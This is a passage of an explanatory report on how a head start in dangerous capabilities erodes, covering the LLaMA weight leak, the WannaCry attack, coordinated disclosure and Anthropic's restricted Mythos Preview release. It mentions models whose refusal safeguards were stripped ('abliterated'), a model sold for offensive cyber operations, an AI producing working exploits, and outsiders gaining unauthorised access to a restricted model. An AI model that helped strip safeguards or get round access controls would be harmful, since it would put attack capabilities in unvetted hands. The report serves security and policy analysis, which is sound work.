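The file also saved people most of the cost of making a model. Meta had used about 82,000 hours of processor time to train the smallest LLaMA. In mid-March, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 adapting it to follow instructions, and called the result Alpaca. Stanford was working within Meta's research licence, so Alpaca shows what could be done with the weights, not the effect of the leak. But the researchers published their method, and people outside the university soon repeated it.

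The licence affected some people who had the weights more than others. *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that the Stanford team held back Alpaca's weights while it discussed them with Meta, but people with bad intentions could use the leaked file. The commentary concludes that openness does more good than harm. That judgement was about the models of early 2023, which were much weaker than today's, and may not apply to a model that can break into computer networks.

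One public post can also supply everyone who wants the file. If 1,000 people a day download it, 10,000 have it after ten days, even if none of them passes it on. A low R then doesn't provide the extra weeks it did in the card example.

### Broadcast and chain spread

An outside observer can't easily tell whether an item was broadcast from a single source or passed from person to person, because either can make it popular quickly. Goel, Anderson and colleagues devised a measure to distinguish the two and applied it to about a billion events on Twitter in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (2016).

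The researchers collected tweets from July 2011 to June 2012 that linked to popular news, video, image and petition sites. For each item a user introduced, they drew a tree linking each person who posted it to the person they had probably got it from. They defined structural virality as the average number of steps along the tree between pairs of people in it. If one person gives a file directly to 99 others, nearly every pair is two steps apart and the average is 1.98. If 100 people pass the file along in a single line, the average is about 34. A tree with many small branches over many generations also scores high.

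Most items hardly spread. The average tree contained 1.3 people, and about 99 per cent of all posts came from the person who introduced the item or that person's immediate followers. Only one tree in 4,000 reached 100 people, which left 219,855 trees to study. Their shapes varied widely, from almost pure broadcasts to long branching chains, but bigger trees were not much more chain-like than smaller ones. Among images and videos with 10,000 posts or more, the median structural virality was below 3, close to the minimum of about 2. For petitions it was between 7 and 8. Goel and colleagues conclude that an item's popularity depends mostly on the size of its largest broadcast.

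The study's data cover links that people wanted to share publicly, while someone holding a secret usually has reasons not to broadcast it. The finding is therefore little evidence of how a leak spreads while it is still private. Once someone posts the secret, though, it resembles the links in the study, and its spread probably depends more on the audience of the largest site or account that carries it than on how many friends each reader tells.

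Two other results matter for anyone monitoring a leak. In one sample, the number of posts rose over time in almost the same way for the most broadcast-like tree as for the most chain-like one, so a curve of downloads would not show how the item is spreading. The researchers also tried to reproduce the Twitter data with a disease model on a simulated network of 25 million people. In the best fit, each person passed an item to only 0.5 others on average, but large outbreaks still happened because a few accounts had up to a million followers. With contacts this uneven, the standard correction for hubs puts R above one, and anyone who looked only at the simple average would wrongly expect the leak to die out.

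### What works before posting and after it

Before a model's weights are posted publicly, the owner can make a leak less likely by giving the file to fewer people, vetting them more carefully, or marking each copy so that a leaked one can be traced. Mistral's chief executive said its leaked model carried such a mark. A mark can discourage someone from posting the file, but it doesn't stop others from copying the file once it is posted. The owner can also keep the weights and let people use the model over the internet, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, so that users never have a file to post.

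Once the weights have been posted, the remaining measures make the file harder to find, run or use. Takedown requests and hosting rules can make it harder to find, though the rules work only if the site enforces them. These measures probably don't stop a determined person with a torrent link, but they can keep the file off the sites where most people look.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in the Transformer article *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that Hugging Face enforces its rules inconsistently. Stokel-Walker counted more than 6,500 models on the site in July 2026 with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which mean that somebody has removed the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. The site's rules forbid models meant for breaking into systems or writing malicious code. In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of the Chinese open-weight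 model GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive cyber operations. Other unrestricted models from the same maker stayed up, as did many from other people.

The number of uncensored models is a poor measure of danger, since many are weak and security researchers use some to look for flaws. The developer of one tool for removing safeguards told Transformer that most of the demand came from legitimate research. But GLM-5.3 suggests that a rule against models built for attacks is easy to get around, because a version that refuses nothing will help with attacks, whatever its maker calls it.

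Hardware requirements can restrict people who already have the file, though perhaps not for long. The user who tried LLaMA on 4 March needed about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory for the smallest model. Six days later, Gerganov's program reduced this to about 4 gigabytes, without new hardware, by storing each parameter less precisely.

Today's largest open-weight models are much harder to run. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. Even at half a byte per parameter, it would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, about 44 times the capacity of a home graphics card with 32 gigabytes. A criminal group could still rent enough machines, but the rental companies would then have a chance to refuse or report a suspicious customer, which nobody has when a model runs on a laptop.

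### How a head start ends without a leak

Even without the leak, Meta could not have kept LLaMA's abilities scarce for long. In late May 2023, less than three months after the leak, an institute in Abu Dhabi published the weights of Falcon-40B, a model of roughly similar strength. Llama 2 followed in July. The leak made a model this capable public about three months earlier than it would have been, unless it also encouraged the later releases, which is hard to rule out.

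Rivals can develop comparable models independently by reading published research, hiring experienced staff, buying chips, and training their own models on the answers of a better one. Several groups have estimated how long open-weight developers take to match the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

| Published | Measure | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
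| October 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 3 months on average |
| May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months on average since January |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity version of the same index | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days |

The first two estimates come from Epoch AI, whose index combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. They suggest that the general lag grew slightly over those months. The cybersecurity figure, from Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, is based on a different set of tests, so it isn't evidence that the general lag has grown again. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the cybersecurity tests, just below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 162 and Claude Mythos Preview at 165, both from April. Some models' scores are based on only a few tests.

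The December figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For each open model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Any single figure therefore depends on how recently somebody released a good open model. The lags at release in Raschka's earlier examples show no steady trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

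These lags may be underestimates. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers haven't seen, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so the general lag of four months could be closer to eight. Developers may also have had their best models for some time before releasing them, which would make the time from first invention to open release even longer.

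An open model is useful to most people only if they can run it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models small enough for a home graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. So even without a leak, a new ability might reach well-equipped groups in about four to eight months and people with a good home computer in about a year. Perfect security for a model's weights can't extend defenders' head start much beyond that, but it can prevent a theft in the first week that would leave them almost none of that time.

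### The falling price

A capability can be public and still too expensive for most people to use, but this protection is also temporary, because the price of a given level of performance falls quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or to roughly one-thirteenth each year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for four hundredths of a cent.

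The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest at the beginning, at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches the score and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, the price falls fastest while defenders are still preparing.

Suppose a capability costs $10 million to use today, perhaps because a model has to run for months to find a serious flaw in a widely used program. If the price falls by a factor of f each year, it will be $10 million divided by f^t after t years.

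| Yearly fall in price | Cost after 1 year | Cost after 2 years | Time until it costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | $770,000 | $59,000 | 2.7 years |
| 4.7-fold | $2.1 million | $450,000 | 4.5 years |
| 2.1-fold | $4.8 million | $2.3 million | 9.5 years |

At the 13-fold rate, a small criminal group could afford in two years a project that only a government or large company can afford today, and many individuals could afford it in three. The lowest rate in the table comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which compares posted prices for AI services after adjusting for model quality. Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models generate much more text while working on a problem.

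The estimates differ partly because Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that can reach an old score, while Zhu tracks what buyers pay across the whole market. Someone who wants last year's dangerous capability at the lowest price would look for the cheapest model that has it, so the 13-fold figure is probably the better guide for estimating a head start. It is still very uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold and 3.2-fold a year for two mathematics tests, and Zhu's figure changes by more than half when the index leaves out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data.

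The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score is also only a proxy for access. Benchmark questions have known answers, but someone attempting a real attack has to pay for failed attempts and for people to check the results, and may need equipment that isn't getting cheaper. The company selling the cheap model may also refuse the request. These obstacles could prevent ordinary people from gaining a capability for longer than one would expect from the table.

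A high starting price adds less time than it seems to, and so does removing most of a leak's holders, for the same reason. If costs fall 13-fold a year, a capability that costs $100 million today will become affordable only about 11 months later than one that costs $10 million.

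## A stolen hacking tool and the WannaCry attack, 2017

Meta could not disable copies of LLaMA once they were posted. A hacking tool is easier to defeat, because it works only while the software it attacks has a particular flaw. If the software's maker issues a patch, an update that repairs the flaw, the tool fails against every machine with the patch installed. In spring 2017, Windows users had such a patch a month before a stolen tool became public and two months before attackers used the tool around the world, but many had not installed the patch.

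### From the theft to the attack

The US National Security Agency (NSA) found a flaw in the part of Microsoft Windows that shares files between computers, and built a tool called EternalBlue that used the flaw to take control of other people's machines. According to a Washington Post report cited in Goodin's *Fearing Shadow Brokers leak, NSA reported critical flaw to Microsoft*, the agency used the tool for more than five years, while some officials discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft. In August 2016 an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools.

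The NSA eventually warned Microsoft, according to the Post's anonymous sources, but the date is not public. One former official said the government decided to alert the affected companies after the August release. Microsoft wouldn't confirm that the NSA was its source. Two events suggest the warning came that winter. In January the Shadow Brokers offered more tools for auction, including one that worked with EternalBlue, and in February Microsoft cancelled its monthly patches for the first time. Microsoft first said in April, in a statement that emptywheel (2017) reproduces, that nobody except reporters had contacted it about the leaked files. That could be literally true if the NSA had described the flaw without mentioning the theft.

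| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases the patch for supported versions of Windows | 0 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | WannaCry begins to spread | 59 |
| 13 May | Microsoft releases the patch for older versions, such as Windows XP | 60 |

The dates come from CERT-EU's *WannaCry Ransomware Campaign Exploiting SMB Vulnerability* (2017), a bulletin from the computer security team of the EU's institutions. Users of supported Windows versions had 31 days to install the patch before anyone could download the tool, and another 28 days before WannaCry. Users of older versions had no patch until the day after the attack.

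The head start also did not protect against every attacker. CERT-EU notes that some quieter campaigns using the leaked tools began before WannaCry. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Hacking Tools Before Shadow Brokers Leaked Them* (2019) reports the security company Symantec's finding that a group linked to China was using some of the NSA's tools almost a year before the leak. As with the atomic bomb, a capable state may have had part of the secret long before it became public.

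### The damage

WannaCry was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without anyone's help. It locked the files on each machine and demanded about $300 to release them. Estimates range from more than 200,000 infected computers in at least 100 countries to more than 300,000 in 150. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) gives the higher figure and puts the economic damage at around $4 billion.

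The best-documented victim is the National Health Service (NHS) in England, the subject of the UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). The attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services. It locked staff out of devices at 34 of them, and the other 46 were disrupted mostly because they shut down systems as a precaution or shared systems with an infected trust. It also infected 595 general practices. Five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere.

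NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and used the usual ratio of follow-up to first appointments to estimate the total at about 19,494. At least 139 patients with possible cancer had an urgent appointment cancelled. No NHS organisation reported harm to a patient or paid the ransom. When the National Audit Office reported in October 2017, the NHS had not calculated what the disruption cost.

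Luck kept these numbers down. Before doing any harm, the worm tried to contact a certain web address, and it stopped if it got a response. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the address on the evening of the first day. Of the 34 locked-out trusts, 29 were in the north, the Midlands and the east of England, and NHS England thinks this is because the worm reached those regions earlier in the day. The damage is therefore a poor measure of how many machines were still open to attack.

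### How many machines were unpatched

Only partial figures exist for how many machines worldwide were unpatched in May 2017. *WannaCry update* (Křoustek, 2017) reports that about 15 per cent of users who scanned their systems with a tool from the security company Avast had not installed the patch. Rapid7 (2017), another security company, scanned the internet and found more than 800,000 Windows machines that exposed the file-sharing service to anyone. Other researchers had confirmed that up to 30 per cent of such machines were vulnerable, which would be as many as 240,000. The scan did not count machines behind firewalls, which the worm could reach once it was inside an organisation.

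By the evening of 14 May, after a weekend of emergency work, 44 per cent of NHS general practices had the necessary patches. The share was probably lower on the morning of the attack.

Patches typically spread slowly. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) uses data showing that, for about half of all flaws, half the patches are installed within about 100 days. At that pace, if every unpatched machine has the same chance of being patched each day, 19 per cent of machines would be patched after 31 days and 34 per cent after 59. Avast's users did far better, perhaps because many home computers update themselves and people who scan for weaknesses are more careful than most. The general practices were only a little ahead of the typical pace.

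### Why patching was slow

Old software accounted for little of the damage, although it was the popular explanation at the time. TechRadar's *WannaCry hit Windows 7 systems hardest, new research shows* cites a figure from the security company Kaspersky that 98 per cent of the computers hit ran Windows 7, for which the March patch was available. About 5 per cent of the NHS's equipment still ran Windows XP, including some medical devices, such as MRI scanners, that hospitals could not update themselves.

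The warnings also looked routine. The patch was one of 18 updates Microsoft released that day, half of them rated "critical", according to Scientific American's *Why Installing Software Updates Makes Us WannaCry*. Companies that run specialised programs have reason to test an update before installing it, because it might break something they depend on. In a survey by the software company 1E, reported by Dark Reading, 86 per cent of businesses said they didn't send out patches immediately.

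The NHS's central technology body, NHS Digital, sent alerts about the patch on 17 March and 28 April, but it could not make trusts act on them. The National Audit Office found that the Department of Health had no formal way of checking whether trusts had done so. NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. On the day of the attack, officials told every trust to report by midnight whether it had installed the patch, which they could have done in March.

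This suggests that the NHS lacked urgency more than time. At the typical pace, another month would have raised uptake only from 34 to 46 per cent. A former Pentagon official told the Post that no senior official had publicly said the flaw was very serious. Before 14 April, a loud warning would have shown attackers which of the 18 updates to study. That reason for keeping quiet no longer applied once the tool was public, but no such warning came in the 28 days before WannaCry.

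### If the tool had come out before the patch

Fortune (2017) reports that when the Shadow Brokers published the tools on Good Friday, security experts at first believed the flaws were still unpatched and warned that amateurs around the world could use the tools. The next day, Microsoft said it had already patched the flaws. Schneier, in *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities*, judges that the patch "prevented a true disaster".

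A rough calculation supports this, though it is only inference. Suppose Microsoft had first learned of the flaw on 14 April and taken two weeks to produce a patch, and WannaCry had still struck on 12 May. Users would have had 14 days to install the patch instead of 59. If they had installed it at the same pace as Avast's users, 85 per cent of whom had it by 16 May, about 66 per cent of machines would have been unpatched when the attack began, compared with about 17 per cent on the actual timeline.

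The worm would also have spread faster. A worm that tries machines at random finds victims at a rate proportional to the share of machines that are unpatched, so four times as many unpatched machines would have roughly quadrupled its growth rate. Because growth compounds, the number of infections before Hutchins stopped it could have increased much more than fourfold, at least until the worm ran short of targets.

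The calculation may exaggerate the difference, since people install patches faster in a public emergency. But the attackers might have struck before 12 May if they had known that no patch existed. The two-week figure is a guess. Microsoft released the Windows XP patch within a day of the attack, but it had already known for at least two months how to repair the flaw.

### Coordinated disclosure

The month between patch and publication in 2017 was partly an accident, but security researchers often arrange such delays deliberately. Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and agrees to stay silent while the maker prepares a patch. The maker may tell a few others, such as companies that use the same code in their own products. The public learns of the flaw when the patch comes out, and the finder may hold back the technical details for a few more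 weeks while people install it. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has traditionally allowed makers 45 days, and Google's Project Zero team has allowed 90. When that time runs out, the finder will publish even if the maker has done nothing.

Everyone who is told about a flaw before it is made public could leak it. Suppose 20 companies use the same faulty code and each has a 98 per cent chance of keeping quiet for 90 days. The chance that all of them do is 67 per cent. Flaws in shared code are therefore the hardest to keep secret, although they also tend to need the longest preparation.

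If the secret gets out early, the others have little reason to stay silent, just as Szilard's pact among physicists failed once the French published. The maker usually releases whatever patch it has, perhaps with less testing than it wanted. If it has none, it can tell users to switch off the affected feature or block it at the firewall. Even a patch released on schedule reveals something about the flaw, because attackers can compare the new code with the old and see what changed.

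Some researchers would rather publish every flaw immediately. They argue that attackers may already know about it, as the Chinese group did with some of the NSA's tools, so secrecy keeps only the users from finding out. Users who know of a flaw can protect themselves before a patch exists. WannaCry partly supports this, since NHS organisations could have kept the worm out by managing their firewalls properly, even without installing the patch. Publication also pressures companies to fix flaws they would otherwise leave for years.

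But attackers usually act on news of a flaw faster than users do. NHS trusts had a complete fix, two alerts and 59 days before the attack, and many still did nothing. They probably would not have reacted better to a technical description without a patch. A disclosure deadline also puts pressure on the maker, without giving attackers the details on the first day. Coordinated disclosure seems the better default for a flaw that nobody is exploiting, but its advantage depends on how likely an attacker is to find the same flaw before it is made public.

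### How often others find the same flaw

Two groups tried to measure this in 2017. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied 207 exploits (working methods of using a flaw) that a private group developed between 2002 and 2016. *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* (Clary, 2017) summarises the results. Outsiders independently found and disclosed less than 1 per cent of the flaws within 90 days and 5.7 per cent within a year. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years before its flaw became public.

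Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found a higher rate. Of more than 2,600 reported flaws in common software, 12.7 per cent had more than one independent finder. The rate was 10.8 per cent for Google's Chrome browser and 21.9 per cent for its Android phone software. An earlier version of the study gave 15 to 20 per cent, but it counted some duplicate reports from Google's automated testing or from the same person. Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged the mistake in *What You See Is What You Get* and also withdrew a claim about how many of the NSA's flaws other people would find, because nobody outside the agency knows what kind of flaws it keeps.

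RAND's exploits came from skilled people who sold or used them in secret, and probably included flaws that were hard to find, while many of the flaws in the other study came from programmes that pay for reports, where a lot of people search the same software. RAND also counted a flaw as found only when someone disclosed it, so its figures would exclude any flaw that a foreign agency discovered and kept secret. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, the head of a company that sells exploits said that in his experience their average life was nearer one year than seven.

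RAND's figure implies almost no risk that someone else will find a flaw during a 90-day silence. The other study suggests a higher risk. More than 60 per cent of its rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first disclosure, so at least one flaw in 16 for Chrome and one in eight for Android were found again in that time. Both studies also predate AI models that find flaws in large numbers, such as the one Anthropic gave to selected companies in 2026, and several people searching with similar models may well find the same flaws.

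Even at the low rate of 5.7 per cent a year, there is a 25 per cent chance that somebody else will find and disclose a flaw within five years of an intelligence agency starting to keep it. Clary nevertheless thought RAND's results made the US government's stockpile look more defensible, but noted that they left out theft, which is how the NSA lost control of EternalBlue. Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* called for governments to report flaws instead of stockpiling them. As a compromise, Schneier proposed letting an agency keep a flaw for six months, with one possible extension of another six.

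### The shrinking time to exploitation

WannaCry struck 59 days after the patch was released, which was not an unusual gap then. Google researchers measure the average time from a patch's release to the first known attack using the flaw. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives their figures as 63 days in 2018, minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven days in 2025. A negative number means attackers, on average, used the flaw before a patch existed. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, describes such early exploitation as routine.

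The average covers only the minority of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and a few that they exploited in secret for months can lower it a lot. It therefore doesn't mean that every new flaw is attacked a week before its patch. Still, the change since 2018 is large. At the typical pace of patching, about 35 per cent of machines would have had the patch after 63 days, whereas none have it a week before its release.

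For a flaw that attackers are already using, a silence of 45 or 90 days mostly protects the attackers. Project Zero has therefore set a separate limit of seven days for such flaws, after which it tells the public even if there is no patch. For other flaws, a long silence before the patch can still work, but delay after the patch is harder to justify. Companies that take a month to test an update are relying on attackers being as slow as they were in 2017, and people who find flaws gain little by holding back details for a month if attackers can work them out from the patch in days.

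## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic deliberately gave software makers a head start, whereas the one before EternalBlue came out was partly accidental. Anthropic had built a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It let about 50 organisations use the model to repair their systems and kept it from everyone else.

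### What Anthropic withheld

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model. Anthropic did not train it to attack software, but it gained that ability as its reasoning about code improved. Given a program and a short instruction, the model reads the code, identifies places where it might fail, tests them and returns a report with a working exploit.

The launch page, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes three of the model's finds. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to gain complete control of a machine from an ordinary user account. The programmers responsible for the software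 had fixed all three before the announcement on 7 April. For many flaws that still had no fix, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. Anthropic can use the hash later to prove that it knew of the flaw, but attackers can't work out the details from it.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with no active defenders. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model at the time of the launch, averaged 16 steps.

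Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, and it had no safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing Mythos Preview. It said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It would first test new safeguards on a less dangerous model, and it hoped eventually to offer models this capable to everyone.

### Who had access, and what they found

Anthropic's programme, Project Glasswing, had 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to about 40 other organisations, which it did not name, so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. It offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay for the model's input and output. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised a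 public report within 90 days.

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The progress report of that date, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), says the internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla had fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

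The headline total comes from Anthropic, and outsiders can't check most of it. The figures for open-source software are more detailed. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects, in which the model reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Security researchers, nearly all from outside firms, examined 1,752 of the serious ones. They confirmed that 91 per cent were real and 62 per cent were as serious as the model had rated them. At that rate, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would be confirmed as serious.

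Fixing flaws took much longer than finding them. Maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects, had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Some asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. The Financial Times, cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access. In October Anthropic moved the members into a broader programme with three levels of access, which security teams can apply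 for.

### Unauthorised access on the first day

A small group gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, they talked on a private Discord channel and guessed the model's web address. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and they had clues to Anthropic's habits from data stolen earlier from Mercor, an AI training company. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, wrote that they were still using the model regularly about two weeks later, though reportedly not for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no effect on its core systems.

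At least one such failure was likely. If each of 50 organisations has a 99 per cent chance of keeping outsiders away from the model, the chance that all of them succeed is 61 per cent. With 200 organisations, it falls to 13 per cent. The actual breach came through one of Anthropic's own suppliers, which a count of partners would not include.

The incident did much less damage than the LLaMA leak could have, because the group could use the model but did not have its weights. They could have shared the address, but every new user would have depended on the same service. Anthropic could close that service, so the difficulty was in noticing the unauthorized users.

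### How Mosk measured the effect of access

Anthropic's terms bar companies controlled from China or Russia from using any of its models. Thomas Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, used this rule to estimate the effect of access to Mythos Preview. The barred companies serve as a comparison group, without which nobody could separate the model's effect from the effects of everything else that changed in 2026.

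Mosk used public data. A disclosed software flaw normally gets an entry in an international list called CVE, with the date, the affected product and often the finder's name. Mosk collected all 176,384 entries from January 2024 to October 2026 and added 720 flaws that appear only in China's national database. The dates when people first reported attacks using each flaw came from two catalogues, one from the US government and one from the security firm VulnCheck.

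The main comparison is between 13 firms with access (the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) and 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to makers of home routers. Few Russian firms publish flaws in the CVE list. Including nine of them added only ten flaws and did not change the result, so in practice this is a comparison with China.

For the six months before the launch and the six months after it, Mosk fitted the equation

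log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access.

N is the number of flaws in a firm's products disclosed in a month, and access is 1 for a partner from the month it joined and 0 otherwise. The firm effect removes lasting differences between firms, and the month effect removes changes common to all firms. β is how much more disclosures grew for the partners than for the Chinese firms.

The estimate of β was 0.784. Since e^0.784 is 2.19, disclosures rose by about 120 per cent relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 flaws per partner per month on top of the previous 29. High-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, so the increase did not consist of trivial bugs. The median time between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, so the increase did not come from old reports that the firms had been holding back.

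### Whether the comparison is fair

The method assumes that, without Glasswing, the two groups' disclosures would have grown at the same proportional rate. Mosk found no clear divergence between the groups in the months before the partners had the model. Setting the launch date a year earlier in the analysis produced an estimated effect close to zero, as it should, since nothing had launched then.

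If the Chinese authorities had told firms to keep quiet about flaws after April, that could also have made the partners' growth look larger than it was. But the number of flaws that Chinese firms published rose from 46 to 62 a month, and the share published by independent bodies hardly changed. These figures would not include flaws that the authorities kept out of every public database.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, as Mosk's alternative estimates show.

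| Comparison | β | Implied rise in disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms, main estimate | 0.784 | 119% |
| Chinese firms, allowing for the partners' own earlier trend | 0.687 | 99% |
| Chinese firms, separating out the effect of Opus 4.6 | 0.486 | 63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, to May 2026 | 0.339 | 40% |

The third row matters because Chinese firms could not use Anthropic's ordinary models either, so some of the main estimate may reflect Opus 4.6, which anyone outside the barred countries could buy from February. The last row compares firms that are more alike, but it covers only the first two months of access, when the effect was still small. Its margin of error is about as wide as the main estimate's, so the smaller effect is harder to distinguish from zero.

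Outsiders also reported more flaws, which is another reason to doubt that Mythos Preview caused the whole increase. The average partner's own staff found about 4 of the published flaws in its products a month before access and 32 after. Reports from outsiders rose more in absolute terms, from about 18 a month to 54. Some of those outsiders may have worked at Anthropic or another partner, but independent researchers had no access. Public AI tools and the attention Glasswing drew to these products probably account for part of the growth.

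Fixes kept pace with the flaws that became public. Mosk found that the partners took no longer than before to fix flaws reported to them by the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers. The estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 per cent. Linux distributions, which package software for users, still shipped fixes for the partners' flaws in a median of one day.

These figures leave out flaws that nobody has fixed yet. The estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, while Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Even allowing for the larger group, many of those flaws probably remain unfixed. Mosk also could not observe whether users installed the patches, a step the NHS failed to take in 2017.

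### Whether it prevented attacks

The share of the partners' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, or about two thirds of the partners' earlier share of 1.4 per cent. A comparison with the 26 large non-Chinese firms suggests that the number of the partners' flaws that attackers exploited did not change.

The two findings are consistent because the partners disclosed more flaws while attackers exploited about as many as before. Before the launch, the partners together disclosed about 343 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them, or 1.9 per cent, within three months. In April and May, the partners disclosed about 675 a month, and attackers still exploited about 6.5, or 1.0 per cent. The extra disclosures alone therefore cut the share by about half. Mosk estimates that the three-month share fell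 by two thirds, after adjusting for the kind of flaw and for changes at the comparison firms, but the margin of error easily includes a fall of half.

The fall in the share is therefore not evidence that attacks became rarer. Any method that finds flaws by reading code would have caused much of the fall, because firms often learn of zero-days (flaws already under attack when they became public) only when they detect an attack. If Glasswing had let the partners fix flaws that attackers were about to use, the number of zero-days should have fallen, but it did not.

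The programme may still have prevented some attacks. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September. The partners have only about four such zero-days a month, so even a large drop would be hard to see in half a year. The counts can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction. Mosk calls the decline in the share merely suggestive, partly because only 13 firms had access.

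There is no sign that attackers used the hundreds of additional published flaws in the first three months. Publishing them could have given attackers new targets, especially among users who patch slowly. The new flaws looked as dangerous as the old ones on a standard scoring system, and working exploit code for the partners' flaws became more common, roughly in line with the number of disclosures. Attackers may already have had more flaws than they could handle.

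The number of attacks the repairs will prevent depends on how many of the flaws attackers would otherwise have found. At the rate in RAND's 2017 study, outsiders would find and disclose about one in 18 of them within a year. The proportion should be much higher when many people are running models like Mythos Preview, which makes each early repair more useful.

### How long the head start lasted

The head start began to run out through independent discovery, not through the break-in.

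| Stage | Date in 2026 | Days after the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's model, GPT-5.5, comes close | 23 April | 16 |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards | 9 June | 63 |
| Fable 5 returns after a government suspension | 1 July | 85 |
| An open-weight model, GLM-5.3, comes close on one index | by early October | about 180 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete AISI's simulated attack, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, and did slightly better on expert-level exercises, according to gentic.news. It was weaker at writing exploits, scoring 40.7 on the ExploitBench test compared with Mythos Preview's 57.2. GPT-5.5 was on sale, with restrictions on risky uses, so the public had a model near Mythos Preview's level within weeks.

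Anthropic launched Fable 5 for everyone, along with the more powerful Mythos 5, on 9 June (the date given by The BC Post). Three days later, the US government's intervention took both models offline until the end of the month.

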